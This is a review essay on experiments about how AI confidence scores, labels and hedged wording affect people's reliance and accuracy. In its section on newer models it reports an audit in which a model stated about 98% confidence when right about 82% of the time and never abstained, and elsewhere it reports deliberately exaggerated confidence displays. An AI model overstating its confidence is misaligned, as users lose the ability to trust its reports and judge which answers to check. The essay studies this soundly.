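### Adding a score to an answer

Kapoor and colleagues had a group that saw Mistral's answers without confidence scores, but did not use it to isolate the effect of showing the scores. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this effect with 1,161 people in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. Participants answered yes-or-no reasoning questions, estimated the probability that they were right, and could then revise their answers. A control group revised without seeing a model's answer, a second group first saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or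 Llama 3.1, and a third saw the answer along with the model's stated confidence.

Seeing an answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Adding the score made no significant difference to accuracy, but it increased their overconfidence. At the start, people overestimated their accuracy by about 4 points. That gap grew by 4.2 points among those who saw only the answer and by 7.6 among those who also saw the score.

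These scores were poor, with GPT-4o's confidence averaging 94% when it was right only 63% of the time. But they did partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and Sun and colleagues report results separately for answers with confidence above and below 90%, which comes close to the comparison missing from the 2024 study. Among people who never saw the score, the gain in accuracy was 13.6 points larger for high-confidence answers than for low-confidence ones. Among people who saw it, the gain was 15.3 points larger. The 1.7-point difference between the groups is smaller than the standard error of either figure. High-confidence answers helped people more because they were more often right, and showing people the score made little difference.

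People who were unsure at the start gained the most, 8.6 points when they saw only the answer and 11.9 when they also saw the score. That fits the claim by Kapoor and colleagues that scores help the weakest participants, but the extra 3.3 points could be due to chance. Overconfidence in this group rose by 7 points without the score and 14 with it.

### Labels that point the right or the wrong way

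In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) chose the confidence labels instead of taking them from a model. Each of 184 people tried 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles (50%), whereas people in a pilot study solved only about 26% alone. A label described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles (high confidence in a right answer, or low confidence in a wrong one), was reversed on seven, and showed moderate confidence on the other five.

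Accuracy rose from first to final answer by 20 points on the eight puzzles and by 2 points on the seven. The labels seem to have had a strong influence. When people started with a wrong answer and the advice was right, they took it more often than not if the label was high, and mostly stayed wrong if it was low. This is better evidence than the density plots in the 2024 study because it compares only cases where the advice was right, so the difference can't be due to advice being more accurate when confidence was high. Some of the difference may still come from the puzzles, since each puzzle had the same label for everyone.

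Fregosi and colleagues describe the eight puzzles as calibrated and the seven as miscalibrated, but calibration is a property of a set of scores, not of a single score. A perfectly calibrated system is wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks 90%, and their definition would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their comparison is closer to one between good and bad discrimination, and every real system is sometimes confident when it is wrong. They also had no condition without labels, so we can't tell from the 20 points how much the labels added to the advice.

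Warning people that a system's confidence is unreliable may not improve their decisions. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), such warnings helped participants understand the miscalibration, but they also made participants trust the AI less and ignore more of its good advice, and decisions did not improve.

### Why exaggerated confidence can help

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) poses a more basic challenge, because it found that people did better when the AI's advice was shown with more confidence than its accuracy justified.

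Their participants chose between two options, such as two art periods for a painting or two cities for a photograph. They answered on a sliding scale, moving closer to an option the more confident they were in it. They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could adjust their answer. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers. It was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 7.4 points, and was right 78% to 90% of the time depending on the task. Without the advice, participants were right 64% to 73% of the time, yet after seeing it they left their answers unchanged in about half of all cases.

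Vodrahalli and colleagues used these responses to train a model of when people move toward advice and how far. They then searched for the way of displaying confidence that would lead to the best final answers, using this formula:

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

A is the advice expressed as log odds, positive for one option and negative for the other, and g(A) is the displayed probability. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the original probability. Increasing either number exaggerates the advice's confidence. If both are 1, for example, advice of 60% appears as 80%, and advice of 80% appears as 92%. The fitted version had a large β, so even low-confidence advice appeared fairly confident.

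The researchers tested this display on new participants, with 50 people in the United States for each of four tasks and 50 in the United Kingdom for each of two. They assigned either the original or the exaggerated advice at random. In the British sample, exaggeration raised final accuracy by an average of 5.2 points (8.5 on paintings and 1.7 on cities). The improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

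The formula preserves the order of the scores, so it worsens calibration without affecting discrimination. In this experiment, the worse-calibrated scores produced better results. The 2024 study had no pair of conditions that differed in calibration but not in discrimination.

A made-up case shows how this can happen. Someone feels 75% sure of an answer but is right only 60% of the time when they feel that way. They are advised to pick the other option, with a well-calibrated confidence of 70%. They take both numbers at face value and keep their answer because 75% is higher. But if their errors are unrelated to the advice's errors, the advice is right in 61% of such disagreements, so they should switch. Showing 85% instead of 70% would get them to do so.

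Exaggerating confidence helps only when the advice is better than the person's own judgment, since it makes wrong advice more persuasive too. The gains were larger on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, and people who did might learn to discount the inflated numbers. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead users and say the method isn't suitable for practical use yet. I wouldn't inflate scores because of their result, but I would test calibrated scores on people before assuming they are best.

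### One score or many

A single percentage hides the fact that a long answer can be reliable in some places and doubtful in others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of these displays:

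- output-level: one uncertainty percentage for the whole response
- relation-level: a diagram of the argument, with a percentage for each supporting or opposing point
- token-level: red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The single percentage and the diagram had no significant effect on agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from an average of 4.25 on a five-point scale with no display to 4.09 with the percentage and 3.96 with the diagram. People who saw the diagram also clicked on fewer links and did fewer searches, perhaps because they felt the checking was already done.

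Accuracy was 66% without a display and between 62% and 65% with one, and the differences were not significant. It was lowest with the single percentage, the display most like the scores in the 2024 study. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's overconfidence and the difficulty of the questions may explain the lack of improvement. The displays also differed in their source as well as their level of detail. The shading came from the model's word probabilities, and the other two came from asking the model how uncertain it was.

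People who saw no confidence display agreed with right answers about 30 percentage points more often than with wrong ones. For people who saw a single percentage, the gap was about 20 points, though the researchers found no significant difference in this gap between the displays. Without the first group for comparison, those 20 points might have looked like an effect of the score.

### Doubt in words

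Most chatbots convey confidence through wording, if at all. In an early experiment with 404 people, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's internal confidence readers pick up. In the study, 122 people read ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 75% to 78%. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of only 59% to 60%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

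Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to write explanations of different lengths in an unsure, somewhat sure or sure tone, and showed them to another 179 people. Readers' confidence in the answers closely followed the tone. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then simulated an honest model by keeping only the cases where the tone matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' confidence was better calibrated in those cases, and it better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

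On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and matching the tone did not make those answers more accurate. Participants who doubted the model's answer probably didn't have a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, but the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. The same problem probably limited what participants in the 2024 study could gain. Outside an experiment, a reader who doubted an answer could look it up.

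The effect of hedges on reliance also varies by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. When expressing strong certainty, GPT-4o was wrong about 15% of the time, and two Llama models were wrong 39% and 49% of the time. The researchers then showed bilingual people trivia questions with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. Participants never saw the model's answer, so they could not use their own knowledge to judge it, which avoids the main problem with the 2024 study.

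GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese, which canceled out the safety benefit of the extra hedging. A model that hedged equally often in every language would therefore not make users equally cautious.

### Answers before and after advice

To measure how much people rely on an AI, researchers need to record each person's answers before showing them the AI's. Suppose two people each end up agreeing with an AI on eight questions out of ten. The first had already chosen those eight answers and ignored the AI's advice on the other two. The second started with two matching answers and switched to the AI's answer on six more. Their final agreement is the same, but only the second person relied on the AI.

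*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used this design with 400 people. Each answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for the logic advice to be right half the time. One group saw the advice unchanged. The others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with improbable words highlighted, or with the final answer removed so they had to work it out from the explanation.

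Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the first answer differed from the advice, 87% of the total on the logic questions. They computed how often people switched when the advice was right and when it was wrong, and divided the first rate by the second. A ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often. These are the results for the logic questions:

| Advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
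|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With final answer removed | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting, the closest of these to a confidence score, reduced overreliance, but people also appeared to follow good advice less often. Final agreement rates alone would have shown only that people followed the AI less. Villavicencio and colleagues found instead that marking words increased agreement, so the effect of this kind of display probably depends on the task and design details.

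Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio, which is odd because it was the same for every answer and so couldn't help people tell which ones to doubt. The evidence for this improvement is also weak (p = 0.04, uncorrected for testing several interventions), and none of the three interventions improved the ratio on the bean task. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. On the logic questions, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. If people had always chosen correctly between their first answer and the advice, it would have reached 62%.

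A larger experiment also gives reason to doubt that general warnings help. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 500 people considered using language models for health information. Messages about the risks lowered their trust but did not make them more confident about when to rely on the models.

Recording people's answers before they see the AI's advice also shows who is more likely to switch. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI. People adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they had been most confident. A study that records only final answers can't separate the effect of people's own confidence from the effect of the displayed score.

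The design makes people think by requiring them to answer first, and Bo and colleagues note that this can itself reduce overreliance. Results from people who have already committed to an answer also may not apply to the many users who ask a chatbot before forming a view.

### Newer models

Mistral 7B had to answer every exam question, but a current model can say that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The firm calls this share the "hallucination rate", and it varies widely between models. A model that answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, gives 15 wrong answers and abstains on the other 15 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although it gives wrong answers to only 15% of all the questions.

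Some strong models still overstate their confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an audit of models that answer questions by searching for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence above 90%. Its average confidence in those answers was about 98%, but about 82% of them were right. The scores were also too similar to help a user decide which answers to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, and its scores varied more. None of the audited models declined to answer a question, even when it did not know the answer, though the scoring did not take abstention into account.

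No published experiment seems to have tested a confidence display with one of the leading models of late 2026. The displays described above used GPT-4o, o1 or older models, or advice that didn't come from a language model. Even in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants judged moves by GPT-4.1 in a puzzle game. Better models also make the question harder to study because, like GPT-3.5 in the 2024 study, they make few errors that a score could help people catch.

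### Effects on agreement, overreliance and accuracy

The strongest evidence is that confidence displays can change how readily people follow advice. Fregosi and colleagues' labels and Vodrahalli and colleagues' exaggerated scores both did this. But the direction of the change depends on the display, and the single percentage in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment had no detectable effect.

The results on overreliance are mixed. Highlighting reduced it on Bo and colleagues' logic questions, but probably also led people to disregard some good advice. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, high-confidence labels on wrong answers made overreliance worse. Sun and colleagues found that the score made people more overconfident but no more accurate.

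Evidence that confidence displays improve final accuracy is weakest. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Villavicencio and colleagues found a significant gain from adding a score, and Steyvers and colleagues found none from matching a model's tone to its confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues found a gain, but it came from making calibrated advice less calibrated. Fregosi and colleagues' 20-point gain came from puzzles where the label always pointed the right way.
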